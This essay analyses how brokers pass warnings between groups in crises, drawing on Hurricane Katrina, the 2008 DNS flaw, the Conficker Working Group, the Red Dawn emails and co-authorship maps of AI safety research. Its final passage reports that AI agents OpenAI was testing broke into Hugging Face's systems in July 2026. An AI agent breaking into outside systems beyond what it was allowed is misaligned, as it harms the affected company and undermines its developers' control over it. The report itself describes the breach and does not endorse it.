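People can also be wrong about which ties they have. Krackhardt and Hanson report that managers can often describe the relationships of the five or six people closest to them, but are usually mistaken about those further away. Jim Calder, the head of field design, was on the margins of the trust network in his division, partly because he regularly told people they were stupid, but Leers believed he was at its centre. Calder saw almost no trust among his staff and had missed the ties that did exist.

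For this reason, Krackhardt and Hanson advise managers to ignore any tie that only one of the two people reports. If Eva lists Finn as someone who would support her in an emergency, it is worth asking Finn whether he agrees.

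## What can a broker do in a crisis, and when does relying on one fail?

If Finn confirms that Eva can count on him, she has one dependable contact in the other circle. She can pass news to that circle through him. She can also translate the news, since Finn's friends may not see what a technical report means for them, and vouch for it by telling Finn how far she trusts its source. Finally, she can introduce Ada and Gita so that they can talk directly.

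Eva needs little more than Finn's phone number to carry news. She can translate it only if she knows what both circles care about and which words each would misunderstand. Her vouching works only if Finn respects her judgement, and he then has to vouch for her to friends who have never met her. Introductions take longer to arrange, but the two circles can then become able to manage without her. If she and Finn set up a call where Dan gets to know Finn and Gita, the circles have the three ties that the open letter needed. But one call may not be enough to make Dan's signature matter to Finn and Gita.

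### Five broker roles

A broker's position also depends on who belongs to which group. In 1989, the sociologists Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez distinguished five roles based on whether the sender, the broker and the receiver belong to the same group. *Brokerage roles in disaster response* (Lind, Tirado and colleagues, 2008) applied this scheme to Hurricane Katrina, which devastated the US Gulf coast in August 2005. The first two examples in the table are adapted from that paper.

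| Role | Who belongs to the same group | Example in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Sender, broker and receiver | A parent agency settles a conflict between two federal agencies that have no direct contact |
| Itinerant broker | Sender and receiver, but not the broker | A local authority carries messages between two federal agencies working in its area |
| Gatekeeper | Broker and receiver | A mayor's aide decides which outside offers of help reach the mayor |
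| Representative | Sender and broker | A hospital manager tells the army what her doctors need |
| Liaison | None of them | A radio club passes a hospital's request for fuel to an oil company |

When Eva tells Finn what she heard from Ada, she is a representative of her circle. When Finn passes it on to Gita, he is a gatekeeper for his own circle. Either of them can stop the news or change it. If Gita sends a question back, they swap roles.

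The William T. Grant Foundation, which funds research on young people, suggests matching the broker's role to the job. A liaison belongs to neither side and can specialise in translating between them. A representative may find it easiest to argue for evidence, because she shares the goals of the people it came from and knows the people meant to use it. That seems reasonable for persuading officials to adopt a school programme. In a crisis, the receivers may discount what a representative says because they know she shares the other side's goals.

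Lind and colleagues studied who played these roles after Katrina. They used interviews with people from the responding organisations to map who communicated with whom in the first 30 days in two communities, Saint Bernard Parish in Louisiana and Bay Saint Louis in Mississippi. Bay Saint Louis had no landline telephones for at least a month and no wireless service for at least five days, so organisations often had to reach each other through a third organisation.

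Relatively few organisations did most of the brokering, and most of them were local. Perhaps they already knew the area and one another, while agencies from elsewhere first had to find out whom to ask. The maps show who was in a position to pass information on, but not whether it arrived in time or helped.

### Keeping people apart or introducing them

A broker can gain from keeping people apart. Lind and colleagues mention the royal chamberlain, originally the servant who looked after a king's private rooms. Nobody could see the king without going through him, so he could grow rich on fees from people who wanted an audience. He would have had no reason to introduce them to the king so that they could make their own appointments.

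Sociologists call such a broker the *tertius gaudens*, Latin for "the third who enjoys", and Burt's theory of structural holes emphasises the advantages of this position. Obstfeld (2005), in *Social Networks, the Tertius Iungens Orientation, and Involvement in Innovation*, contrasts it with the *tertius iungens*, "the third who joins". This broker introduces strangers or helps people who already know each other work together. Obstfeld studied an engineering division of a car manufacturer and found that people inclined to do this were more involved in innovation. He argues that a network full of gaps exposes people to new ideas but makes it harder to bring everyone together to carry them out.

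The same problem arises on a Friday night, once the news has spread and people have to act on it. A broker who wants to stay indispensable might insist that all questions go through her, which would slow everyone down even if she were honest. But a broker can also have good reasons to keep people apart for a while. Eva may have promised to protect a source, or may want both circles to judge the evidence separately before they discuss it, as the outer members of the hub-and-spoke groups did in the murder mystery.

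### Burt's constraint measure

A broker who introduces her contacts to each other gives up some of her advantage, and Burt's constraint index can show how much. According to the documentation of igraph, a software package for network analysis, constraint is higher if a person has fewer contacts, or contacts with stronger ties to one another. For person i, the formula is

Cᵢ = Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ + Σₖ pᵢₖ pₖⱼ)²

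Here pᵢⱼ is the share of i's relationships, weighted by strength, that she devotes to contact j, and k is each of her other contacts in turn. The second term in the bracket measures her indirect dependence on j, through other contacts who are in touch with j.

Suppose a relief worker has three equally strong contacts who don't know one another. Each gets a third of her attention and adds (1/3)², or 1/9, to her constraint, which totals 3/9, or 0.33. If she introduces them all to one another, everyone in the group of four has three ties. Each contact still gets a third of her attention directly, and now also gets 1/3 × 1/3 through each of the other two, for a total of 5/9. The square of 5/9 is 25/81, so the three contacts together bring her constraint to 75/81, or 0.93. Her constraint has nearly tripled, but her contacts now have three ties to one another that don't depend on her.

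In the two circles of five, if all ties count equally, Ada's constraint is 0.73 and Eva's is 0.53. Eva's acquaintance with Finn accounts for the difference.

Low constraint has predicted certain kinds of success well. Researchers have used the index to study promotion, pay, job security, patents and how much capital firms raise, and Burt used it to study good ideas. But these outcomes come from months or years of ordinary work. A low score means that someone could hear different things from different people, but not that she will answer her phone at night, pass the news on or be believed. I know of no reason to expect managers who win promotion to be better at any of these.

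The index may also not measure what its name suggests. Someone in a fully connected group of twelve bridges no gaps, but her eleven contacts give her a constraint of 0.33, the same as the relief worker had before her introductions. *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* describes simulations of more than 80,000 networks, in which differences in constraint came overwhelmingly from how many contacts people had and how evenly they divided their attention. Gaps between the contacts added almost nothing. In real data on investment banks, constraint correlated at 0.992 with a simpler index that ignores those gaps.

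Constraint scores do reflect gaps when people have the same number of contacts. James and Robert, Burt's invented examples, each have seven contacts but score 0.33 and 0.20. But most studies compare people with different numbers of contacts, so the gaps may have had little effect on the results. This suggests that crisis planners who pick brokers by their constraint scores may mostly be picking people with many contacts. The paper takes no position on whether Burt's theory is correct.

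### Restaurant managers in the pandemic

Li and colleagues studied a chain of Chinese barbecue restaurants during the first months of COVID-19. The restaurants had to switch quickly from serving tables to takeaway and delivery, so waiters and cooks who had rarely needed to talk had to work out new routines together. The final sample included 111 restaurants, each with one manager, and 3,014 employees. In May 2020, staff reported how often they had communicated with each colleague before the pandemic, and in June they reported how often they had since it began.

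Li and colleagues measured a manager's brokerage by the share of his contacts who were not redundant, which falls when his contacts talk to one another. They compared changes in this score with the network among the staff, excluding the manager. Employees rated how well their restaurant was adapting, for example by finding new customers and learning new skills. Company records showed customers served per 100 working hours and staff cost per customer from February to August.

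Where a manager's brokerage rose, messages between employees passed through more people (a standardised coefficient of 0.21), and staff communicated less overall (−0.34). Restaurants where messages passed through fewer people and staff communicated more had higher ratings for adaptation. Those with higher ratings gained customers and cut staff costs faster. Tightly knit groups within the staff made no difference to adaptation once Li and colleagues accounted for the other two measures.

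Managers who talked to more of their staff did not cause the same problem. Where more employees reported frequent contact with the manager, the network among staff became denser and its paths shorter. A manager can apparently be central without keeping staff from connecting with each other.

However, the first part of this result is close to true by definition. When a waiter and a cook who both know the manager start talking, the manager's brokerage score falls and the staff network becomes denser, whether or not the manager introduced them. Li and colleagues did not measure what managers intended, so they can't tell whether a manager brought staff together or they started talking on their own. When they measured brokerage by betweenness instead, changes in a manager's brokerage had no significant effect on how the staff communicated.

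The link to business results is also very weak. A rise of one standard deviation in brokerage was associated with longer paths and less communication among the staff. Through these two changes combined, it was associated with customer growth that was only about 0.045 standard deviations slower. The simple correlation between a manager's brokerage during the pandemic and customer growth was −0.01. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that staff adapt better when they can talk to each other directly, but little evidence that a manager who acts as a go-between seriously harms a restaurant's business.

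### Overload, delay and distortion

A broker falls behind when questions arrive faster than she can relay them. Suppose the four other people in Eva's circle each have one question an hour for Finn's circle, and Eva needs ten minutes to pass on each question and ten more to bring back the answer. That makes 80 minutes of work every hour. Her backlog grows by 20 minutes an hour, so after six hours a new question waits two hours before she starts on it. A single group call would clear most of the queue.

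Government planners made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. *Collaboration amid crisis*, a teaching note on the Katrina response, criticises American disaster policy for assuming that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the states would identify what was needed and tell other agencies. This approach works worst in a catastrophe, when time is short, the needs are extraordinary, and a central coordinator can't describe them all in detail. Agencies that wait for a request may do nothing, although they could have guessed what people needed.

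Spreading the work over more people should help, and *Learning to connect in action* (Nespeca, Comes and Brazier, 2024) simulates how this might happen. The model is based on disaster response in Jakarta, where the researchers interviewed responders in 2018. A United Nations information officer there described "becoming a reference for everyone asking about mailing lists", a role that seems to have grown out of other people's habits. In one version of the model, people collected information from their contacts at random. In the other, they learned which contacts gave them relevant information and went back to those.

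In the model, learning helped more people become effective brokers when the sources of information were stable. When the situation changed rapidly, learning helped only if there were about 20 or more contacts between groups. With fewer, too much of the work fell on too few people. The figure of 20 depends on the model's assumptions, so it can't serve as a target for a community of a different size. But the result suggests that a few well-placed brokers may be enough in a slow crisis and not in a fast one.

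News can also change on the way. Ada's report reaches Gita through Eva and Finn, so it is told three times. If each telling has a 90% chance of keeping the important details right, they have a 73% chance (0.9³) of reaching Gita intact. For example, Eva may leave out a caveat that she thinks is obvious, and Finn, who has never met Ada, can't tell that it is missing. Eva can avoid most of this risk by forwarding Ada's original message or putting Ada on the phone to Gita.

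### Distrust from both sides

A broker needs both groups to trust her, and a crisis can make each suspect her of working for the other. Burt (2015) notes that groups in contact can develop stereotypes of each other and tell stories about "those people". A person who deals with both may then become the odd one out. Network models of brokerage typically ignore this, Burt notes, so Eva might score highly on every index even though her friends have stopped telling her things.

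Cultural differences can limit a broker even without hostility. THIS Institute's *Understanding knowledge brokerage and its transformative potential* summarises a study of people whose job was to bring health research and medical practice closer together. The researchers shadowed the brokers, sat in on meetings and held two focus groups, and found that the cultures and structures of both fields limited what the brokers could change. Qualifications and contacts that earn respect in one field may count for little in the other.

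Nespeca and colleagues cite earlier case studies in which formally appointing someone to link two groups was not enough to get information flowing between them. The appointee also had to take an interest in the job, and it helped if others recognised her authority to negotiate for her group. An organisation that names a crisis contact on paper may therefore find that nobody calls her.

The broker could become a full member of both groups, but David Krackhardt has argued that ties embedded in shared groups restrict what a broker can do. If Eva only knows a few separate people, she can adapt what she says to each of them. If she belongs to two close circles, the members of each tell one another what she said and expect her to follow their rules. Ada's circle might agree to keep the alarming news quiet until Monday, while Finn's expects its members to share any warning at once. Eva can't satisfy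 both, and the circle she disappoints will soon find out. Gould and Fernandez's scheme can't represent this dilemma because it assigns everyone to exactly one group.

The reply to Krackhardt is that the friendships that constrain Eva also make her believable. Finn's friends would have good reason to trust a warning from her, because they all know her and she would lose five friendships if she misled them. This is Coleman's argument about closure, applied across a boundary. InfoCo's managers likewise turned to people from other departments with whom they shared several project teams.

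Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the two groups want the same thing. After a flood, both want to rescue people, and a member of both can speak freely to each. Divided loyalties become a problem when the news is confidential, or when one group might have to give something up for the other's safety. An acquaintance with fewer obligations may then find it easier to pass on a warning, but listeners have less reason to believe her.

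### What a second broker changes

The two circles lose contact if either Eva or Finn is ill, on a flight or unwilling to talk. If each has an independent 20% chance of being out of reach over the weekend, the link has a 36% chance of failing (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Unused bridges also tend to lapse even without a crisis.

Now suppose Dan knows Gita, and the same odds apply to them. Both links fail at once only 13% of the time (0.36²), if the failures are independent. If Dan knew Finn instead, the circles would still depend on Finn and would be cut off 23% of the time. A second broker therefore helps most when the new tie shares neither person with the first.

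Dan's tie to Gita also reduces Eva's betweenness from 56% to 22%, the same as that of Dan, Finn and Gita. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Big networks are shaped by key individuals* (2020) describes a method that separates a broker's activity, based on how many ties it mediates, from its exclusivity. The researchers applied it to climate adaptation projects around Lake Victoria and to water and sanitation programmes in Central America. Eva may be as busy as before, but she is no longer the only link between the groups. If she withholds news or insists that everyone go through her, people can ask Dan.

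Two brokers also make mistakes easier to catch. If Eva is the only broker and her link garbles the news 10% of the time, Finn's circle may have no reason to question a wrong version. If Dan's link also carries the news, is equally reliable and fails independently, both versions are wrong only 1% of the time. In another 18% of cases exactly one is wrong, and the two accounts will probably disagree, so Finn and Gita will know they have to check even though they can't tell which to believe.

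These benefits shrink if the brokers are not independent. Two employees of the same company may get the same order to keep quiet, and two people who use the same messaging service both lose contact when it goes down. If Dan and Eva both heard the news from Ada, their agreement shows that neither garbled it, but not that Ada was right. Somebody should ask Dan where he heard the news before Finn's circle counts him as a second source.

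## How have computer-security and pandemic experts combined trusted circles with wide contacts?

Computer-security researchers and epidemiologists are often in Ada's position. They learn of a danger early, but other people control the software, schools or hospitals that have to change. Three groups of such experts tried to spread a warning and get people to act on it, one about a flaw in the internet's naming system in 2008, one about the Conficker computer worm in 2009, and one about COVID-19 in early 2020. Famous cases like these are a selected sample, since few people study circles of experts whose warnings led to no action.

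### A flaw in the internet's naming system

Early in 2008, the security consultant Dan Kaminsky was looking for a faster way to deliver video online when he found a flaw in the domain name system, which is roughly the internet's phone book. Attackers could use the flaw to send people who typed in their bank's address to a fake website. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), his test attacks took as little as ten seconds. Kaminsky realised the danger only after he had chatted about the idea with a friend.

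The flaw was in the system's design, so many competing companies had to change their products. Kaminsky called Paul Vixie, president of the Internet Systems Consortium, a nonprofit that maintains the most common naming software. Kaminsky explained the problem in 20 seconds and answered Vixie's objections in another 20, and Vixie then told him never to mention it on a mobile phone again.

It is unclear how close the two men were, so their tie is hard to call strong or weak. Vixie's standing among naming experts is easier to judge. According to Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet, we have a problem*, he told most of them to get on a flight to Seattle without saying why. Some grumbled, but 16 experts and suppliers met at Microsoft's offices in nearby Redmond on 31 March, a few from as far away as Finland. They couldn't assess the flaw beforehand, so they presumably came because they trusted Vixie.

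The group settled on a stopgap that cut the chance that an attacker's guess would succeed from about one in 65,000 to about one in a billion. But attackers often study a fix to find the flaw it repairs, so any company that released its fix early would put the others' customers at risk. They all agreed to hold their fixes until 8 July, and Kaminsky would explain the flaw at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August. As in Chwe's model, each company could commit because it heard the others do the same. The planned talk also kept them to the schedule, and whenever a company complained about the cost of the work, Vixie pointed to Kaminsky.

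After the meeting, CERT, a security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, contacted about 150 suppliers by encrypted message. Faber (2008), in *Responsible Disclosure*, explains that CERT did this in two rounds. It first sent a survey that gave no details, only to find out which suppliers had written their own naming software. It then sent the technical details and the timetable. The companies released their fixes on 8 July, 14 weeks after the meeting, and the details were still secret.

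Security researchers outside the group were suspicious. Kaminsky had asked them not to speculate in public about the flaw for 30 days, and some thought he was promoting his conference talk. Network administrators had to install a fix that clashed with some corporate firewalls, but they didn't know enough about the flaw to weigh that trouble against the danger. On 9 July, Kaminsky swore a handful of leading sceptics to secrecy and told them everything. They changed their minds, and one, Thomas Ptacek, publicly urged people to install the fix. Kaminsky concluded that "You can't vouch for your own bug." He had involved the suppliers from the start, but no hackers like himself.

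On 21 July, a full explanation of the flaw appeared on the website of Ptacek's employer. Ptacek, one of the people Kaminsky had let in to win support, said he had meant to publish it only after the talk. Attack code followed within two days, and attacks were confirmed by 30 July. Shortly before the leak, however, the German researcher Halvar Flake had published his own guess at the flaw after reading a few basic sources such as the German Wikipedia, so the secret might not have lasted until August anyway.

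The 13 days between the fix and the leak were still useful. In one set of servers that Faber monitored, the vulnerable share fell from 62% shortly after the release to 25% a month later. Faber concluded that the long private stage had added minimal risk. But he worked for CERT, which had coordinated much of the response, and he was judging after things had gone fairly well. If a criminal had found the same flaw in May, many companies would have had no fix ready.

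### The Conficker Working Group

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It appeared on 21 November 2008 and infected Windows machines that lacked a recent security update. Every day, the infected machines used a formula to generate 250 web addresses, then checked them for new instructions from the worm's unknown author. Once researchers worked out the formula, they could register the addresses before the author did.

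*Conficker Working Group* (Rendon Group, 2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that many security companies noticed the worm at once. For two months, researchers discussed it on several private email lists, and some registered addresses one by one. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that one company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 a day and paying for them itself. On 28 January 2009, it asked for help from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses. The same day, the Shadowserver Foundation, a security group, set up a mailing list for the effort.

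Six days later, many of the people involved were in Atlanta for a conference on threats to the naming system, which the organisers had planned for other reasons. There they met ICANN's managers, an FBI agent, and the companies that run address endings such as .com and .org. Vixie was there too. By the time the group announced itself to the public on 12 February, it had secured every Conficker address for the next ten days.

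The worm had been spreading for 68 days before the mailing list was created, but the group went public only 15 days later. It moved this fast largely because its core members already knew one another or had a friend in common. One member estimated that 80–90% of the people on the list had worked on other such efforts. ICANN agreed to waive its registration fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. Rival companies pooled their data on servers at Georgia Tech, which they regarded as neutral.

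In late February, the author released a version that, starting on 1 April, would choose from 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 countries. The group needed help from the operators of those countries' address endings. Afilias, a company already in the group, managed about a dozen of them, including those of Honduras and Belize, but many of the other operators were outside the members' usual circle. ICANN approached the operators through whatever contacts it had. Some contact details were wrong or led to someone with no authority to act. Some operators wanted a court order first, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Most still cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked all the addresses.

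Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed thought the effort had kept the worm's author from using the infected machines for a major attack. But this is largely a self-assessment, because all 15 interviewees were members and the core members reviewed the draft. The author may never have planned such an attack, or the publicity may have scared him off. A week after 1 April, he sent the worm new instructions through direct links between infected machines, which blocking addresses couldn't prevent. He used them to spread spam software and fake security warnings.

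### Where the Conficker circle was slow or wrong

The group made its worst mistake in March, when it failed to register some addresses in time and the author used the gap to upgrade more machines. (The Rendon Group gives the number of missed addresses as two in one place and three in another.) Members were mostly volunteers with other jobs, and nobody had enough time to check the lists twice, a problem that trust did little to solve. A few interviewees thought that two or three paid staff might have prevented some of the errors.

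The group also did badly at cleaning infected machines, and some members called this part of its work an "absolute failure". At least five million machines were still infected when The Rendon Group did its interviews. To clean them, the group needed internet providers to contact their customers, but members approached the providers mainly through people they happened to know. Other members thought cleaning so many machines had never been realistic.

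Some useful people were missing from the group. The research institute SRI published an analysis of the worm on 4 February, and members shared it widely although nobody from SRI belonged to the group yet. One researcher who joined more than a month late said that "nobody invited us". A colleague of his wasn't invited either and never considered that he could join. The group would admit newcomers whom members could verify, but it didn't look for them. This is probably a common weakness of dense circles, because members can see that the people they know are already there.

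Relying on the same people for every emergency is also risky. One interviewee said the community had already failed to handle two such threats at once, and that Zeus, another malicious program, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker". Some members also expected the fight to be short, so they never started one task that would have taken at least six months. They later regretted not preparing for a longer effort.

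An earlier attempt without a wider group failed. In late 2008, the security company FireEye, with some help from Microsoft and others, used the same method against Srizbi, a network of infected machines that sent spam. FireEye kept the criminals out for about two weeks, but they regained control when it could no longer afford the registrations. The Conficker group, through its wider contacts, brought in people who could remove that cost.

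### The Red Dawn emails

The third group consisted of doctors and public health experts, many of them inside the US government. Duane Caneva, chief medical officer at the Department of Homeland Security, had hosted the group's emails since January 2020, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in The New Civil Rights Movement's *Total Incompetence*. He began with "a small core of medical experts and friends", and the group gradually grew to dozens. Several members had helped write a national pandemic plan in the mid-2000s, according to ABC News' *As coronavirus threatened invasion, a new 'Red Dawn' team tried to save*. The group named its emails "Red Dawn", apparently after a 1984 film about a foreign invasion of the United States.

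Carter Mecher, a medical adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs, was the most insistent. *Any Way You Cut It, This Is Going to Be Bad* (2020), an article on Military.com, reports that by 28 January he was warning that the World Health Organization and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were "behind the curve". He also called for schools to close, then colleges. Even his friends seem to have found this excessive at first, because he reminded them, "You guys made fun of me". They may only have been teasing, but experts who trust one another can still be slow to accept what one of them says.

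Caneva started a new thread on 24 February. The next day, according to American Oversight's *We Are Flying Blind*, Mecher sent a chart showing that the virus might kill up to 1.7 million Americans. KFF Health News reports that he also advised planning as if hospitals would not have enough protective equipment.

Mecher was right that the CDC was behind. ProPublica's *Internal Emails Show How Chaos at the CDC Slowed the Early Response* also describes an agency that underestimated the virus and communicated poorly with local officials. But the best-known messages may make the whole group look more reliable than it was, because journalists went through the emails when the pandemic was already under way and quoted the warnings that had come true. A fair assessment would also count the group's mistaken predictions.

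It is much less clear that the emails changed any decisions. ABC News counts 25 federal officials who received them at some point. The recipients included the Surgeon General and senior medical advisers in several departments. But an adviser has to persuade someone with the power to close schools, such as a governor, and that person may be hearing something different from the CDC. With dozens of people on an email, each recipient may also assume that somebody else will take it further. One person quoted by ABC News said, "We didn't act quickly enough", which suggests that the warnings had a limited effect at best.

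### Admission and vetting

Before Conficker, security researchers had several standing email lists whose managers vetted every member. The working group vetted people the same way, and an applicant could join if a member knew them or could find someone who did. Such vetting takes little time, and a member who recommends the wrong person puts their own reputation at risk.

Vetting through acquaintances works less well as a group grows. By late March, the Conficker list had at least 300 people on it, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. Most participants knew some of the others, but Piscitello thinks it unlikely that anyone knew them all. If each member independently had a 1% chance of leaking, a group of 15 would have an 86% chance of keeping its secret (0.99¹⁵), while a group of 300 would have a 5% chance.

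The Conficker group responded by splitting into subgroups for tasks such as analysing the worm and cleaning infected machines. Nearly all the interviewees approved and wished the group had done it sooner. But the subgroups didn't always tell one another or the core group what they were doing, so the members lost some of the benefit of having different experts in one conversation. Core members sat in every subgroup and could have acted as brokers between them, but nobody had the job of reporting back.

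People were included in the response to the naming flaw mainly because their company's software needed fixing. CERT's first survey was a good way to find them because suppliers could answer it without learning anything dangerous, and CERT could reach companies that nobody in Redmond knew personally. The survey would not have worked for choosing people to give confidential advice, because a company's need for a fix is little evidence of its employees' judgement.

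### When secrecy helps

Secrecy about the naming flaw protected people because criminals could have used the details at once. The Conficker group had less reason for secrecy, since the worm was already public and its author could tell that someone was blocking his addresses. Still, he might have learned from the members' discussions which of his methods they understood. The Red Dawn group faced no human adversary who could exploit its analysis, so it had no such reason to keep it private. Privacy probably let officials speak more frankly than they could in public, but it also kept outside experts from checking or using Mecher's figures.

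Secrecy makes it harder to get strangers to act. Kaminsky had to ask thousands of administrators to trust him, and he could convince the sceptics only by telling them the secret. Secrecy also causes quarrels inside a group. Members of the Conficker group who had agreed not to talk to the press resented those who did, and some asked why others could brief paying clients when they themselves had to keep quiet.

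### Links to people with authority

The people Kaminsky and Vixie invited to Redmond could do much of the work themselves because their companies made the software. US government experts also attended the meeting, and US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team, publicly backed the fix on the day of its release.

A good relationship from one crisis can go unused in the next. Eight months later, the same team was barely involved in the fight against Conficker. Some researchers had recognised the danger by January, but nobody added US-CERT staff to the group's list until mid-March. Several members had told friends at the FBI, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies without consulting one another, so different parts of the government may have heard different versions.

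Most members who commented also complained that officials read the group's emails but told it little in return. A few members learned more through personal contacts. Officials presented some of the group's research word for word in classified briefings without naming the source. This was rude, and it could have been dangerous, because the researchers had worked fast and needed somebody to check their results. An analyst who had seen the original might instead take the briefing for independent confirmation, just as Finn's circle might count Dan as a second source when he and Eva had both heard the news from Ada.

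The recommendations that the Rendon Group wrote with the core members include an official procedure for alerting the US government. Piscitello also wanted more formal channels, with correct contact details for every operator, but he warned against replacing the informal ones. Some people can't take part in a formal body for legal, political or personal reasons, and a formal agreement can't make an unwilling operator cooperate.

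### From private circle to public action

The three groups went public in very different ways.

| Step | Naming flaw | Conficker | Red Dawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in the field saw the problem | About February 2008 | 21 November 2008 | By January 2020 |
| A small group formed | 31 March | 28 January 2009 | January |
| Many more people joined or got the details | After 31 March | March | By late February |
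| The public learned of the group's work | 8 July | 12 February | 11 April |

Kaminsky's group told the suppliers first and the public afterwards, so people could install a fix as soon as they heard of the flaw. The Conficker group announced itself before it had the international contacts it needed. Four days later, the worm's author released a new version that seemed to be a direct response to the group's methods. He might have done so anyway, since he could see that someone had taken his addresses. Either way, the group then had only a few weeks to win over operators in more than 100 countries.

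The Red Dawn members tried to keep a low profile, and the public learned of their emails because the *New York Times* requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. They may have thought they could achieve more by working inside the government than by criticising it openly. If they had agreed in January to publish their analysis by a certain date unless the agencies acted, the deadline might have pressured officials as Kaminsky's talk pressured the software companies. But several members would have been criticising their own employers, and could have lost their jobs or their access to the people they were trying to persuade.

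## How is the AI safety community connected today?

The Rendon Group interviewed members of the Conficker circle and found out how it formed. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of the AI safety community. The closest substitutes are two studies of co-authorship and a few events in 2026 that left a public record of who told whom.

### A map of 200 papers

*What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 paper by two social science PhD students, maps the ties among 1,815 authors from 363 institutions who wrote 200 AI safety papers between 2015 and 2025. As in Pan and Saramäki's study, a tie means a joint paper. Over 95% of the authors belong to one connected component, so a chain of co-authors links any two of them.

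Long author lists make large components easy to form. A paper with 50 authors puts all 50 in the same component, whether or not they have ever spoken. The students gave each pair of authors on a paper with n authors a tie of strength 1/√(n − 1), which is 1/7 for each pair on the 50-author paper, compared with 1 for two people who write a paper alone. The weaker ties still connect all 50 authors.

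The map also suggests that many brokers are researchers who have had more than one affiliation. Fewer than 10% of authors gave different affiliations on different papers, but they make up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness (the share of shortest paths that run through a person). Most of them changed institutions in mid-career, often between a university and a company. Researchers who move this way keep their old co-authors and gain new ones, so we would expect them to be brokers.

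The two percentages can't both refer to all 1,815 authors. A quarter of the authors is about 454 people, and 60% of 454 is 272, but 10% of all the authors is only 182. Presumably the students ranked only people whose betweenness was above zero. The overlap also comes partly from how the two measures are defined, because both require an author to have at least two papers on the map. An author with only one can't have different affiliations across papers, and she can't lie on a shortest path between two others because all her co-authors already have ties to one another.

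Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more of the papers than any other institution, but elite universities are much more central in the network of institutions. The students conclude that the companies are fairly insular. If so, the people most likely to see a dangerous development first have relatively few research partners outside their own companies.

Readers who commented on the map doubted that 200 papers were enough. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme in which newcomers work with experienced mentors, has contributed to about 185 papers. He guessed that adding the papers of similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. The mentors in these programmes come from universities and companies, and fellows may give their university as their affiliation, so universities may look more central than they are. The students agreed that this was possible and said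 they would check.

Another commenter objected that the students had chosen the papers by hand, partly from reading lists that reflect certain people's view of the canon. The students replied that every such sample is opinionated. The missing fellowships probably matter more for crisis coordination. A programme that brings fellows together with mentors from several companies may create the overlapping ties that joint action needs, and a map of famous papers would miss many of those ties.

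### The gap between safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, while safety researchers worry more about systems that deceive people or escape their control. A government might well consult both groups in a crisis. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two groups work together.

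The researchers started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checked the results with a language model, which left 6,442 papers. They counted an author as a safety specialist if all the keywords in the author's papers were safety terms, as an ethics specialist if they were all ethics terms, and as mixed otherwise. The network consists of the 4,564 authors who wrote at least two of the 6,442 papers.

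Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics, but this figure seems to leave out the ties of mixed authors, who are 51% of the network. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties are with others in safety, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties are with others in ethics. If specialists had ties only to specialists, there would be 36 ties between the fields and 77 within ethics for every 100 within safety. The share within a field would then be 177 out of 213, or 83.1%, which matches the reported figure.

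The result therefore seems to apply only to specialists. It is still striking, because only about half of their ties would stay within their field if they chose co-authors without regard to it. But the mixed authors, who outnumber both kinds of specialist combined, are presumably best placed to pass a warning between the fields. Some of them may be poor brokers, since a single ethics keyword in a safety paper was enough to classify its author as mixed.

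Chains of co-authors are also long. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics specialist are within five steps of each other. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was 21.5%, so the division between the fields explains only a small part of the distance.

Some of the separation comes from disagreement. Critics of AI safety argue that focusing on speculative disasters takes money and attention away from people whom AI harms now. Engineers, in turn, can find calls for justice too vague to build into a system. A safety researcher who warns an ethicist about a danger may first have to convince her that it isn't another distraction.

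### Removing the best-connected authors

The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics specialists, and the top 5% lie on 88.1%. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite, but most of this concentration would exist even without a divide between the fields. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the top 1% still lie on 52.9% of the paths, because people with many co-authors lie on many paths of every kind.

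Roytburg and Miller tested how fragile the connection is by removing the authors with the most co-authors, up to 200 of them, and measuring the paths again. After 100 removals, the top 1% lay on none of the paths. Roytburg and Miller take this as evidence of extreme fragility, but the result is almost automatic because they had already removed more than twice as many people as the top 1% contains. The share also fell to zero in both of the randomised networks they used for comparison. The top 5% still lay on 81.8% of the paths after 100 removals and 50.8% after 200, slightly more than with shuffled labels.

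In a related and more informative test, removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of ties within a field from 83.1% to 90.7%, so the share between safety and ethics fell from 16.9% to 9.3%. The best-connected people therefore account for a disproportionate part of the contact between the two fields. A crisis is unlikely to remove 400 researchers, but it could easily keep the top 46 busy, because journalists, government ministers and their own employers would probably all call them first.

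### What joint papers can't show

Neither study shows who trusts whom or who would answer a call at night. Two people on a 50-author paper may be strangers, and people who have shared a house for years may never have written anything together. A paper from 2016 counts as much as one from 2025, although its authors may have lost touch since. Funders and government officials seldom write research papers, so most of them are missing from both networks. The friendships Cotra described between safety people in the Bay Area and staff at AI companies are probably missing too, unless the friends are also co-authors.

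Roytburg and Miller's data also leave out preprints and companies' technical reports. A company that lets its staff talk freely to outsiders but seldom publish with them would look more isolated than it is.

### From OpenAI to Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, but had reported it to law enforcement.

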